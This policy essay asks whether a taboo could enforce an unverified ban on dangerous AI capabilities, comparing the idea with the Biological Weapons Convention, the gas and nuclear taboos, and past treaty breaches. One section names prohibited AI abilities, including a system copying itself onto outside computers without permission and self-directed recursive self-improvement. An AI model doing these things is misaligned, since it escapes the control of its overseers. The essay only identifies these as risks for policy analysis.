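# Could a taboo against dangerous AI capabilities hold without verification?

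## The question and the treaties behind it

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty whose members promise never to develop or possess germs or toxins for hostile use. It took effect in 1975, and almost every state belongs to it. It has no inspectors, so a good part of whatever force it has must come from governments' fear of disgrace if a violation becomes known.

Governments and scientists have begun to call for similar bans on AI systems with certain abilities, which they argue are too dangerous for anyone to build. But states have not agreed on how to check whether a rival, or a company on a rival's territory, is complying with such a ban, and they may not do so for years. So it matters whether the disgrace of breaking a ban could be enough to sustain it until then. The biological weapons treaty has operated under roughly those conditions for half a century, which makes it the obvious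 case to examine.

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct that actors expect of one another. Stigma is the disgrace attached to an act or object, and therefore to anyone linked with it. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, not merely disadvantageous. A defence ministry that considers a weapon and rejects it because of the likely outcry is following a norm, whereas under a taboo nobody there would propose the weapon. To outsiders, both cases look the same as a ministry simply finding the weapon useless. Bentley (2023), in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, argues that revulsion has always been a major reason why states so rarely wage biological war, but she also lists rival explanations: the weapons are hard to make and control, an infection can spread back to the attacker, and the victim may retaliate in kind.

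Verification means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, by which the parties to a rule check one another's compliance. It does not include informal detection, in which a defector, a journalist or an intelligence service exposes a violation. A treaty with no verification can still benefit from informal detection.

Norms about weapons also differ in what they forbid. A use norm, such as the one in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, forbids using a weapon. A development norm forbids creating or possessing it at all, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

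### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol was a response to the gas warfare of 1914–18. Gas caused over a million casualties and over 100,000 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of State's page *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*. The Protocol prohibits the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods". Lentzos, in *Biological Weapons*, a King's College London course text, describes the inclusion of bacteriological methods as almost an afterthought, since nobody at the time saw signs that armies were taking up biology.

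States remained free to make and store the weapons they had promised not to use, and some attached reservations that limited the promise to wars between signatories. Roosevelt's policy in the Second World War illustrates how such a norm works. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, yet he told the Axis powers that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed chemical weapons, and that Americans would use them only if the enemy did so first. He relied on both shame and the threat of retaliation, and it is hard to say which was effective. The record since 1925 is mixed but better than one might expect. Japan began a large biological weapons programme soon after governments signed the Protocol, and used the weapons on Chinese civilians. Even so, the article *Is a Strong, Workable Biological Weapons Convention Feasible?* counts only a handful of breaches in the Protocol's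 first 75 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. The first is weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, which are banned outright because medicine doesn't need them. The second is the agents and toxins themselves. Biology is dual-use, meaning the same organism can serve peaceful and harmful ends, so an outright ban on these would have shut vaccine factories and hospital laboratories. The convention instead bans any agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing forbidden germs. This rule is known as the general purpose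 criterion.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a culture is legal depends on the reason for having it, and its type and amount are evidence of that reason. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a small stock of a dangerous bacterium, but not a stock far larger than vaccine work could need, even if nobody has yet put it into a weapon. The wording also covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, so an organism that no one could make in 1972 came under the ban as soon as someone could make it, whereas a fixed list would have needed amending each time.

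The purpose of a biological programme, however, is hard to observe. Lentzos notes that nuclear programmes leave signatures detectable at long range, and that militarily significant chemical programmes need large plants and stockpiles that are visible from overhead. Biological programmes have few features that are both unique to offensive work and visible to outsiders, and much offensive research, development, production and testing looks the same as defensive work. The U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which ended the American offensive programme in 1969, confined biological work to defence but expressly allowed research into offensive aspects "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". A laboratory working under that clause may run many of the same experiments as one preparing an attack.

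Two further articles deal with suspected breaches. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise, directly or through the United Nations, but it does not oblige a suspected state to open its buildings to inspection. Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council, along with all possible evidence, so the accuser needs evidence before any investigation begins. If the Council does start an investigation, every party must cooperate with it.

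The Security Council veto is a worse problem. Its five holders include the United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's three depositary governments. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, points out that a permanent member can block the investigation of a complaint against itself or a friendly state, as well as the verdict. Neutral and non-aligned states, led on this point by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, had wanted an initial fact-finding stage exempt from the veto, but they failed to get it. When Sims wrote, nobody had ever used the complaint procedure.

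The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, grew out of a promise in Article IX of the biological treaty to keep negotiating a chemical ban. Like the biological treaty, it forbids development and possession and judges chemicals by purpose. But its members must also declare their stocks and production plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague sends inspectors to check the declarations, watch the destruction of weapons and visit parts of the civilian chemical industry. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects. During the negotiations, many governments ran trial inspections at chemical and military sites and adjusted the draft rules in response to what went wrong.

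The biological treaty has nothing comparable. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange data on their permitted activities. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that compliance and verification are again under discussion, among seven topics before a working group of member states. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference.

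Membership has since become nearly universal. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 states parties and four states that signed but never ratified. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same total for December 2025. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, but the UN's figure is the better one to rely on. Some of the gaps are in the Middle East. UNODA's older *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* shows Egypt and Syria as signatories only, and Israel as neither signatory nor party.

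### Why the negotiators accepted a ban without inspectors

For most of the post-war period, diplomats dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain separated them in July 1969, when it submitted a draft convention on biological weapons alone to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the forum in Geneva for arms control talks. The Soviet Union responded in September with a draft covering both, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race.

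The United States sided with Britain. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept stocks of them to deter an attack or retaliate against one. Those states would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others were not arming. Biological weapons presented fewer such difficulties, so a ban on them did not need to wait for a reliable ban on chemical weapons. On this argument, a state asks for inspectors when it is giving up a weapon it thinks it needs.

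The United States gave up germ weapons after deciding that it did not need them. Soon after taking office, Richard Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological policy, the first in over 15 years according to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He announced the result on 25 November 1969. The country renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons but kept its right to retaliate with them, and it renounced every method of biological warfare unconditionally. In February 1970 the White House extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons usually produced by living organisms. The government then dismantled its biological weapons programme, destroyed considerable stockpiles and converted the facilities.

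The decision reversed the usual order of arms control. A major possessor gave up an entire class of weapons before any treaty required it, as shown in a passage reprinted by CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon also backed the British draft, which until then only Canada had supported, and said he hoped other nations would follow. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any.

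Nixon gave a practical rather than a moral reason for renouncing biological weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, read those words as a judgment about poor military utility. Lentzos gives some support to that reading, noting that the regular military had never made the weapons part of its thinking and planning. But she also reports that elaborate trials over the Pacific in 1968 convinced the programme's scientists that the weapons worked, and that the renunciation caught them off guard. The military had less faith in the weapons than their makers did, and that probably made them much easier to give up.

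It also made an unverified treaty easier to accept, because a country that has already disarmed loses little by promising to stay disarmed, even if it cannot check the other signatories. That reasoning holds only if a rival's secret programme poses no great danger. The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty, and from April to August Soviet and American diplomats worked out a common text. Sims calls the result gutted. The earlier British drafts had contained an explicit ban on use, some restraint on research, and a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating certain alleged breaches, and the common text dropped all three. Sims thinks Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, seem to have wanted almost any biological treaty finished quickly to clear the way for SALT I, the agreement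 on strategic nuclear arms that the two powers concluded in May 1972. When the two delegations submitted identical drafts on 5 August, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands agreed to do so by late September, after some improvements to the text.

The General Assembly commended the treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate, and passed its own domestic ban instead. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham" and did not join until 1984.

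Some of the negotiators wanted to codify an existing taboo, which inspectors would not have helped them do. Bentley writes that this was officials' explicit aim, and the American diplomat James Leonard spoke of getting the taboo "on the books". The treaty's text partly supports her account. Its preamble declares that the use of germs as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but it expresses no comparable disgust at developing or possessing them, which is what Article I bans. Article I does not mention use, and the parties confirmed only in 1996, in the final declaration of a review conference, that the treaty covers it. In 1972, the drafters were using an old revulsion against spreading disease to support a much newer ban on developing and possessing the weapons.

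### What a prohibited AI capability could mean

A prohibited AI capability would be an ability that a rule forbids anyone to create in an AI system. One candidate is uncontrolled self-replication, where a system copies itself onto outside computers and keeps running there without permission. Another is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. The version that worries people most has no human directing it. A third is the ability to give an untrained person enough help to make a biological weapon, against which Patrick and Barton want national and international guardrails. People who build a weapon generally know what they are building and can choose not to build it. A developer who trains a general AI model on a very large body of data gets a broad range of abilities together, and discovers some of them only by testing the model. The knowledge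 of biology that helps a vaccine researcher may also help a poisoner, and there is no separate stockpile to destroy. The general purpose criterion gives less guidance here than it does for germs, because a company can have a model with a dangerous ability while sincerely intending no harm. A ban modeled on Article I would have to settle whether it forbids the ability itself, the intention to produce it, or the decision to go on training after tests show that it is close.

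## How a weapon becomes taboo

Most new weapons, from the crossbow to the firearm, were condemned at first and then became ordinary, but poison gas did not. The political scientist Richard Price draws this contrast in *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo*. His *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) tries to explain it with a method taken from Nietzsche and Foucault. A genealogy traces how people came to hold a moral rule, accidents included, without assuming that the rule follows from the nature of the thing it forbids. On his account, a weapon need not be uniquely horrible to become taboo, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to create a taboo on purpose, but the taboo on gas owed a good deal to luck, which is discouraging.

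### A ban on a weapon nobody had

In 1899 delegates to a peace conference at The Hague agreed to outlaw shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which no army yet had. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered. The American delegation refused to join, and one of its members noticed that the others were inclined "to attach odium" to its position, so dissenters faced some disgrace even before the weapon existed.

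The same conference banned poison with no real debate. The historian Capozzola, interviewed by MIT News (2013), traces the disdain for poison to antiquity, when people thought it a treacherous and dishonourable way to fight. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, considers it too easy to say that gas simply inherited this disdain. The old rule against poison gave critics of gas words to condemn it, but it did not stop armies from using gas. Nor did all the soldiers who encountered gas recoil from it, as that explanation would suggest.

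On 22 April 1915, at Ypres, German troops released chlorine from cylinders. The declaration did not strictly cover this, because it referred to shells. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than smashing men to pieces with howitzers. Every major power went on to use gas, but there was still some hesitation. The French at first forbade shells filled with phosgene, a more lethal gas, and relented only when the situation at Verdun looked critical in early 1916.

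Experience of gas did not settle whether using it was immoral. Many soldiers grudgingly accepted gas as they grew familiar with it and with the defences against it. In Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front*, tanks embody the horror of the war more than gas does. The strategist Basil Liddell Hart, himself a gas casualty, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

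Price thinks the declaration marked gas off as a separate category of weapon, even though it failed to prevent gas warfare. With other weapons, outrage attached to particular uses, such as firing on civilians or shipwrecked sailors. Any use of gas caused controversy, even against soldiers in a trench, and Price attributes this largely to the fact that governments had already outlawed it.

The next step was unintended. After the war the chemical industry wanted protective tariffs, and the chemical warfare departments of the American and British armed forces wanted to avoid being disbanded in peacetime. Both had reason to exaggerate the danger. In 1921 the *New York Times* ran a headline, based on reports that the US Chemical Warfare Service circulated, saying that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas warfare repeated such claims for their own purposes,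 so nobody corrected the exaggerations until they had created demand for a ban.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, with limits on its use against cities. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. Delegates agreed because they believed they were only restating earlier bans, and because the clause would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each agreement drew its authority from the one before, starting with a declaration that its signatories had thought trivial.

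The Protocol's early record was poor. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that the Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, but when it was suggested that gas might be used in Spain, British diplomats investigated and warned of the consequences. Price and Tannenwald think linking the rule to "civilised" conduct made gas harder to use among industrial powers and easier to use on everyone else.

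In the Second World War, the main European belligerents kept their gas in storage. Whatever their reasons, later politicians treated this restraint as evidence of how bad the weapon was. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq, someone said chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't. Because gas was used so rarely, civilians also didn't get used to it as they did to bombing, so each new attack shocked people as if it were the first.

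By the 1980s, governments had largely stopped disputing the rule against chemical weapons. Iraq gassed Iranian troops, denied it until the last year of the war, and then pleaded self-defence while endorsing the general rule. Germany had attacked the rule itself in 1915. Price and Tannenwald take the difference as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. I think it shows only that a government could no longer reject the rule in public, which has some value but did not stop Iraq from using gas.

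### Nuclear weapons and the stages of a norm

The nuclear taboo developed differently. The American public widely supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which caused less destruction than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months before, and commanders saw it as a continuation of the same bombing strategy. The stigma came later, as thermonuclear weapons made proportionate use look absurd. It then spread to every nuclear weapon, including small ones that a general might find useful on a battlefield with no civilians.

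In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) defines the taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, rather than as the record of non-use. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain the whole record, because nuclear states also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. She claims only that any explanation of the record is incomplete without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it.

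She also distinguishes several effects of such a norm. It restrains conduct, here by forbidding first use. It creates categories, such as "weapons of mass destruction" and the "civilised" state that does not use them. It can also shield other weapons from criticism by drawing attention to one class, so that very destructive conventional bombing looks acceptable by comparison.

The histories of gas and nuclear weapons can both be compared with the best-known general model of how norms develop, from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In this model, a norm first emerges when committed campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade some states to adopt it. Once roughly a third of states have adopted it, including those whose participation matters most, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades. Other governments then join because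 they want to look legitimate and fear being left out. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop debating it.

The nuclear taboo fits the start of this model fairly well. Tannenwald credits peace and antinuclear movements with much of the early work, which the American government consistently resisted. The gas taboo fits badly, because the legal rule came before the campaign and the weapon's own promoters created much of the fear. The model still helps distinguish joining a treaty from believing in its rule, since a cascade of states can join well before anyone finds the weapon unthinkable. About forty nations ratified the Geneva Protocol in its first decade, by the count in The New York Review of Books, but many of them reserved the right to retaliate with gas.

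### What else could have kept gas off the battlefield

The fact that a weapon went unused does not establish that a taboo was the reason. Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative, and it explains Germany's case well. Price himself accepts that this fear largely restrained Hitler, even at moments such as the Normandy landings, when gas might have been decisive.

Jeffrey Legro proposed another explanation in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), which compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to restrain all three before the Second World War, but only the restraint on gas held. He attributes the difference to military culture. An armed service prepares for the kind of war it believes in, and gas had little place in how the European armies expected to win, so they were not ready to use it when war came.

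The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* that gas works worse than high explosive for a modern army. A mask and suit costing a few hundred dollars can protect a soldier from gas, but no soldier can carry armour against a one-ton bomb. Lingering gas also obstructs the army that used it, a serious drawback for forces that win by moving fast. The armies that have used gas since 1918 have mostly been weak ones fighting other weak ones, as in the Iran–Iraq war and in Syria.

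His best evidence is that the United States and Russia have refused to join the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, yet both began destroying their chemical stockpiles under another treaty. He says this pattern would make little sense if morality were the cause, and concludes that great powers ban weapons only after the weapons have stopped being useful to them.

Price and Tannenwald reply that armies have often judged gas favourably and that the dispute over its usefulness was never settled. Weapons also improve when armies invest in them, so gas may be less useful partly because stigma discouraged investment. Stigma may also partly explain why Legro's armies were unprepared. Price cites evidence that legal restraints were partly responsible for the low priority Germany gave to chemical weapons. But Devereaux can answer that both superpowers spent the Cold War looking for a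 good use for gas against each other and never found one. I think he has the stronger argument about wars between strong modern armies.

The Pacific war is the most useful place to separate these explanations, because there they predict different things:

- If fear of retaliation was the cause, the United States should have used gas once Japan could no longer answer in kind.
- If low value was the cause, American officers should have reported that gas would not help.
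- If military culture was the cause, preparation should have followed each service's habits, whatever the law said.
- If a taboo was the cause, leaders should have refused gas even when it was available, useful and safe to use.

Some evidence supports the taboo as an explanation for why the United States did not use gas against Japan. Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses", which counts against the claim that officers saw no use for it. American forces also had much less to fear from Japanese retaliation than Germany's enemies had from German retaliation, though Price and Tannenwald go slightly too far in saying there was no threat at all, since Japan had gas and used it in China. Roosevelt was staunchly opposed to using gas.

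Other evidence suggests that the taboo against chemical weapons had limits. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and that year General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) uses the episode to argue that a taboo can lose its hold on individuals when it conflicts with another norm they feel bound by. The war ended soon afterward, so we don't know whether Truman would have approved the proposal. Roosevelt's personal opposition to gas may therefore have accounted for much of the earlier restraint. I think the stigma mattered most early on, when it kept gas out of ordinary military planning, and offered much weaker protection once somebody powerful wanted to use it.

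### How deep the taboo runs in the public

Historians have only a handful of decisions to study. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino instead ran a survey experiment on Americans, published as *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria and the president had to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. The odds of success varied randomly between groups. When both strikes had a 90 percent chance of working, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had a 45 percent chance, about half did.

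The study concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and depended largely on their military usefulness. If people had treated nuclear use as unthinkable, the odds of a strike succeeding should hardly have mattered. Those who opposed a strike seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave survey respondents a story about a ground war with Iran. The president could either continue the war, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Close to 60 percent approved of the bombing, and approval was about as high in a version where it killed two million civilians.

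These results are limited evidence because the questions were hypothetical, the respondents were from one country, and members of the public do not launch weapons. A taboo may be stronger among officials who would have to face allies afterwards, and no survey can detect the options that advisers never put forward. Still, the pattern resembles Marshall's proposal. Restraint required little sacrifice while an adequate substitute existed, and large numbers of people gave it up when it required more.

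### AI capabilities set against the ingredients

The cases suggest that a weapons taboo draws on a clearly defined category, revulsion, visible victims, a record of abstention, and disgrace for violators. Prohibited AI capabilities fit some of these better than others.

A clear line helped the taboo against gas weapons a great deal. Hughes's absolute ban was cruder than the graded limits his experts preferred, but it lasted better, partly because anyone could tell when somebody had broken it. The nuclear taboo is equally crude. Uncontrolled self-replication by AI might support a similar line, since a system either has done it or has not. Recursive self-improvement looks much less suitable, because AI systems can take over research gradually, without crossing a line on any particular day. Help with biological weapons is also a matter of degree, and specialists will disagree about how much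 more than a textbook a model can offer before it is too much. AI experts would probably recommend graded thresholds, as the gas experts did in Washington. They might be right on the merits, but graded thresholds could make a taboo harder to form.

Revulsion is more likely to attach to a model that helps someone spread disease than to software that copies itself. Critics of such a model can draw on existing disgust at poison and plague, as early critics of gas drew on disgust at poison, while self-copying software arouses fear in some people and curiosity in others. The history of gas suggests that fear may be enough to create a taboo, since much of the interwar dread came from people promoting the weapon. AI researchers who warn about their own field could have a similar effect, but the gas lobby was defending a small military department, and AI has hundreds of millions of users who like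 what it does for them.

Dangerous AI capabilities have fewer visible victims than the weapons that became taboo. If nobody has used a capability to kill people, there are no victims to photograph, and if an AI system did contribute to an outbreak or a large cyberattack, investigators might argue for years about how much it had contributed. This hurts the prospects for a taboo less than it might seem, because few civilians encountered gas in the First World War, and Price thinks that inexperience made the later fear of it more powerful.

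I think the record of abstention is the hardest part of a weapons taboo to reproduce for AI. Everybody could see that the European armies had not gassed one another in the Second World War, so politicians could cite that abstention decades later without knowing the reasons for it. Outsiders cannot tell whether an AI company chose not to train a dangerous model, tried and failed, or succeeded and kept quiet, so even a long period of real restraint would leave little evidence to cite.

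The remaining factor is disgrace. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that compares AI with earlier arms control, that biological and chemical weapons bring shame on their owners, whereas leading in AI brings prestige and holding back makes a state or company look weak. Dasdan states this in a couple of sentences without testing it, but the claim matches how governments talk about national AI leadership, and the money AI earns is a further incentive not to hold back.

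A weapon can lose its prestige, though. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology, and few people in those countries think so now. Gas went from a feared weapon of great powers to what Price calls "a marker of international pariah status". Both reversals took decades. People also admire AI mostly for its general ability, so a company could in principle be admired for its model and disgraced for one thing the model can do. But the same round of training produces both the general ability and the dangerous one, so the public would have to condemn part of a product it admires as a whole.

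Opinion polls look more promising at first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about superhuman AI, defined as systems that outperform people in every area. About 64 percent said that developers should wait to build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or never build it. Only about 5 percent favoured the current fast development with little regulation.

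The survey question grouped people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, and only the second group holds anything like a taboo. It also asked respondents to give up something they did not yet have. The nuclear experiments suggest that such answers can change a lot once the forbidden option offers a clear advantage over the permitted one. Broad public support can also fail to move a government. In 1922 a poll found Americans almost unanimously in favour of an international ban on chemical weapons, but a lobby of chemical warfare officers, leading chemists, manufacturers and veterans later kept the Geneva Protocol stuck in a Senate committee.

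## What states did under a biological weapons ban with no inspectors

At least three governments worked on biological weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention: the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. Critics cite these cases as proof that a ban without inspectors is worthless. But the treaty has 189 members, and the American government, which has looked for violations longer than almost anyone, currently accuses only two of them of running an offensive programme.

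### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and it greatly expanded the programme after signing the treaty. Lentzos traces the expansion to a small group of influential scientists who wanted to use genetic engineering, then just emerging in the West, to give germs properties that Western intelligence could not predict. Western agencies probably knew about the existing military laboratories and were watching them, so the government built a second network in the civilian economy, called Biopreparat. It passed for a commercial pharmaceutical enterprise and did make medicines.

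By the end of the 1980s, Biopreparat controlled about three dozen institutes, reserve production plants and other sites, from Leningrad to Siberia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Lentzos puts its staff at at least 30,000 and notes that many people think the number was substantially higher. Estimates for the entire programme, including military laboratories, reach 60,000 or more. The range is wide partly because many of these people did ordinary pharmaceutical work, and some may not have known what else their employer did.

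American officials began to suspect violations soon after the Soviet Union signed in 1972, when spy-plane photographs appeared to show new buildings going up at Soviet weapons sites that should have been cleared out. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, and formally found it non-compliant in 1984. Soviet officials denied everything until a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected and the Soviet state had collapsed. In 1992, two decades after the signing, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued into his own presidency.

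The admission led to an attempt at inspection outside the treaty. British and American experts had already visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work there was offensive, despite their hosts' assurances. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. Western teams saw more Russian civilian sites, and Russian teams saw American and British ones, including Pfizer plants. But the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s.

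An American aid programme did better with the civilian half. It tore down the main production plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, cleaned up much of the test site in the Aral Sea, and paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Russia's defence ministry refused the Americans access to its military sites, and three key military institutes remain closed to outsiders. Russia has since withdrawn its admission and now officially maintains that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. The fullest history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), concludes that the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that the Soviet programme had closed.

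### Whether the ban helped the Soviet programme

Some critics even argue that the treaty encouraged the Soviet effort. They reason that once the United States had destroyed its biological weapons, a secret Soviet arsenal would have no equal, and that without inspectors the Soviet Union could cheat at little risk while the treaty kept the United States disarmed. The timing fits, since the Soviet program expanded after the signing.

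But the United States had already disarmed before the treaty. Nixon made that decision in 1969 for his own reasons, and nothing suggests that he would have reversed it if the Geneva talks had failed. At most the treaty made it harder for a later president to rearm. It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders believed that the United States had disarmed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. A government that thinks its rival is cheating arms itself out of fear rather than to exploit an honest rival's weakness. Lentzos's explanation, that ambitious scientists were promoting a new technology, does not depend on either motive.

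The treaty's lack of inspectors matters on either of the first two accounts. Inspections would have made cheating riskier for a government that hoped to exploit American disarmament, and they might have reassured one that feared American cheating. The critics therefore have a fair case against an unverified ban, but a weaker one against banning the weapons at all.

An AI ban could run into both problems. A laboratory that cannot see into its rivals' data centres may assume they are breaking the ban, as Alibek's colleagues did about the Americans. The temptation to exploit rivals who comply depends on how valuable the banned capability is. Biological weapons were worth little to the Soviet Union, since Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that its programme cost billions of roubles and added nothing to its security. But if a banned AI capability gave its owner a large military or scientific lead,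 each developer that kept the ban would make breaking it more rewarding for the others.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. Before ratifying, it was not fully bound by the text, although signatories are expected under international law not to defeat a treaty's purpose. Its biological weapons programme began in the 1970s, lapsed, and resumed in the mid-1980s during the war with Iran. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it did not use them.

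After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up these weapons and invited it to ratify the treaty. Iraq ratified that June but kept hiding its programme. UN inspectors had the power to go almost anywhere in Iraq, yet it did not admit to producing agents until July 1995, or to filling weapons with them until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Iraq is weak evidence about whether the norm works, because its government had never fully accepted the ban and because force and Security Council resolutions ended the programme. It is better evidence about inspection, which had unusually strong legal backing there and still took four years.

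South Africa was a full member from 1975. Its programme, Project Coast, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and wound down in the early 1990s as apartheid ended. The military ran the research through front companies that looked like private laboratories. Officially, the programme was for defence against chemical attack in the war in Angola, but much of the biological work was aimed at killing individual opponents of the government without leaving evidence of murder. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard testimony about it in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

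Project Coast was tiny next to Biopreparat, but in one respect it is more worrying. South Africa's government was already under heavy sanctions and its neighbours had no biological weapons, yet it still found a use for them. Much of the case for relying on low military value assumes that a state wants weapons to win battles. This government wanted poisons for its secret police. Such poisons require no large stockpile or aircraft, and a rival's army does not deter their use.

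### Counting the programmes

Many states also gave up biological weapons. Most of the main combatants in the Second World War researched them, and nearly all of those states stopped. Britain, Canada and the United States had ended their offensive work before the treaty opened for signature. South Africa stopped during its transition to majority rule, and Iraq stopped under compulsion. Libya announced in 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, and the American government commended it for this two years later, according to DefenceTalk's *State Department Issues "Report Card" on Weapons Agreements* (2005). As far as anyone knows, most of the remaining members never had a programme, and some, such as Kiribati, could hardly have run one.

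Estimates over time of how many states had programmes are much less reliable than the individual cases. American officials used to say that about four states had offensive programmes when the treaty opened for signature in 1972. In 1989 the CIA director, William Webster, told Congress that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. Those figures suggest that programmes spread rapidly after the ban. The American government now accuses two states of having offensive programmes, which suggests that the ban eventually succeeded.

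Neither trend means much, because the figures count different things. Webster's number included countries that American intelligence merely suspected. The current finding covers only states that the government is willing to accuse in an unclassified document, and it defines a programme as "a leadership-approved effort" to acquire or keep biological agents for use as weapons. A country with suspicious laboratories but no known approval from its leaders would have been counted in 1989 but not now.

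### What governments allege today

In its annual report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) judges that the two accused states, Russia and North Korea, have offensive programmes in violation of the treaty. It describes the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia, and points to expensive renovations, still under way in 2024, at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It notes that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. It claims to know of a dedicated national programme in North Korea, but gives little public evidence beyond the country's technical abilities.

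The findings on China and Iran are more cautious. The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it was in breach of the treaty for several years after joining in 1984. The department has no information that China ever destroyed what it had, and it worries about China's current military research on toxins. It is also concerned that Iran could turn legitimate research into weapons production if its leaders ordered it. The department admits that it does not know whether they have decided to keep that option open, and that it has trouble telling Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would prohibit.

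Iran's case is the closest to the problem with AI. A country can have the people, equipment and knowledge to make something forbidden quickly, and a sound peaceful reason for having them. Under the general purpose criterion, whether the country is violating the ban depends on its intentions, which outside governments have to guess.

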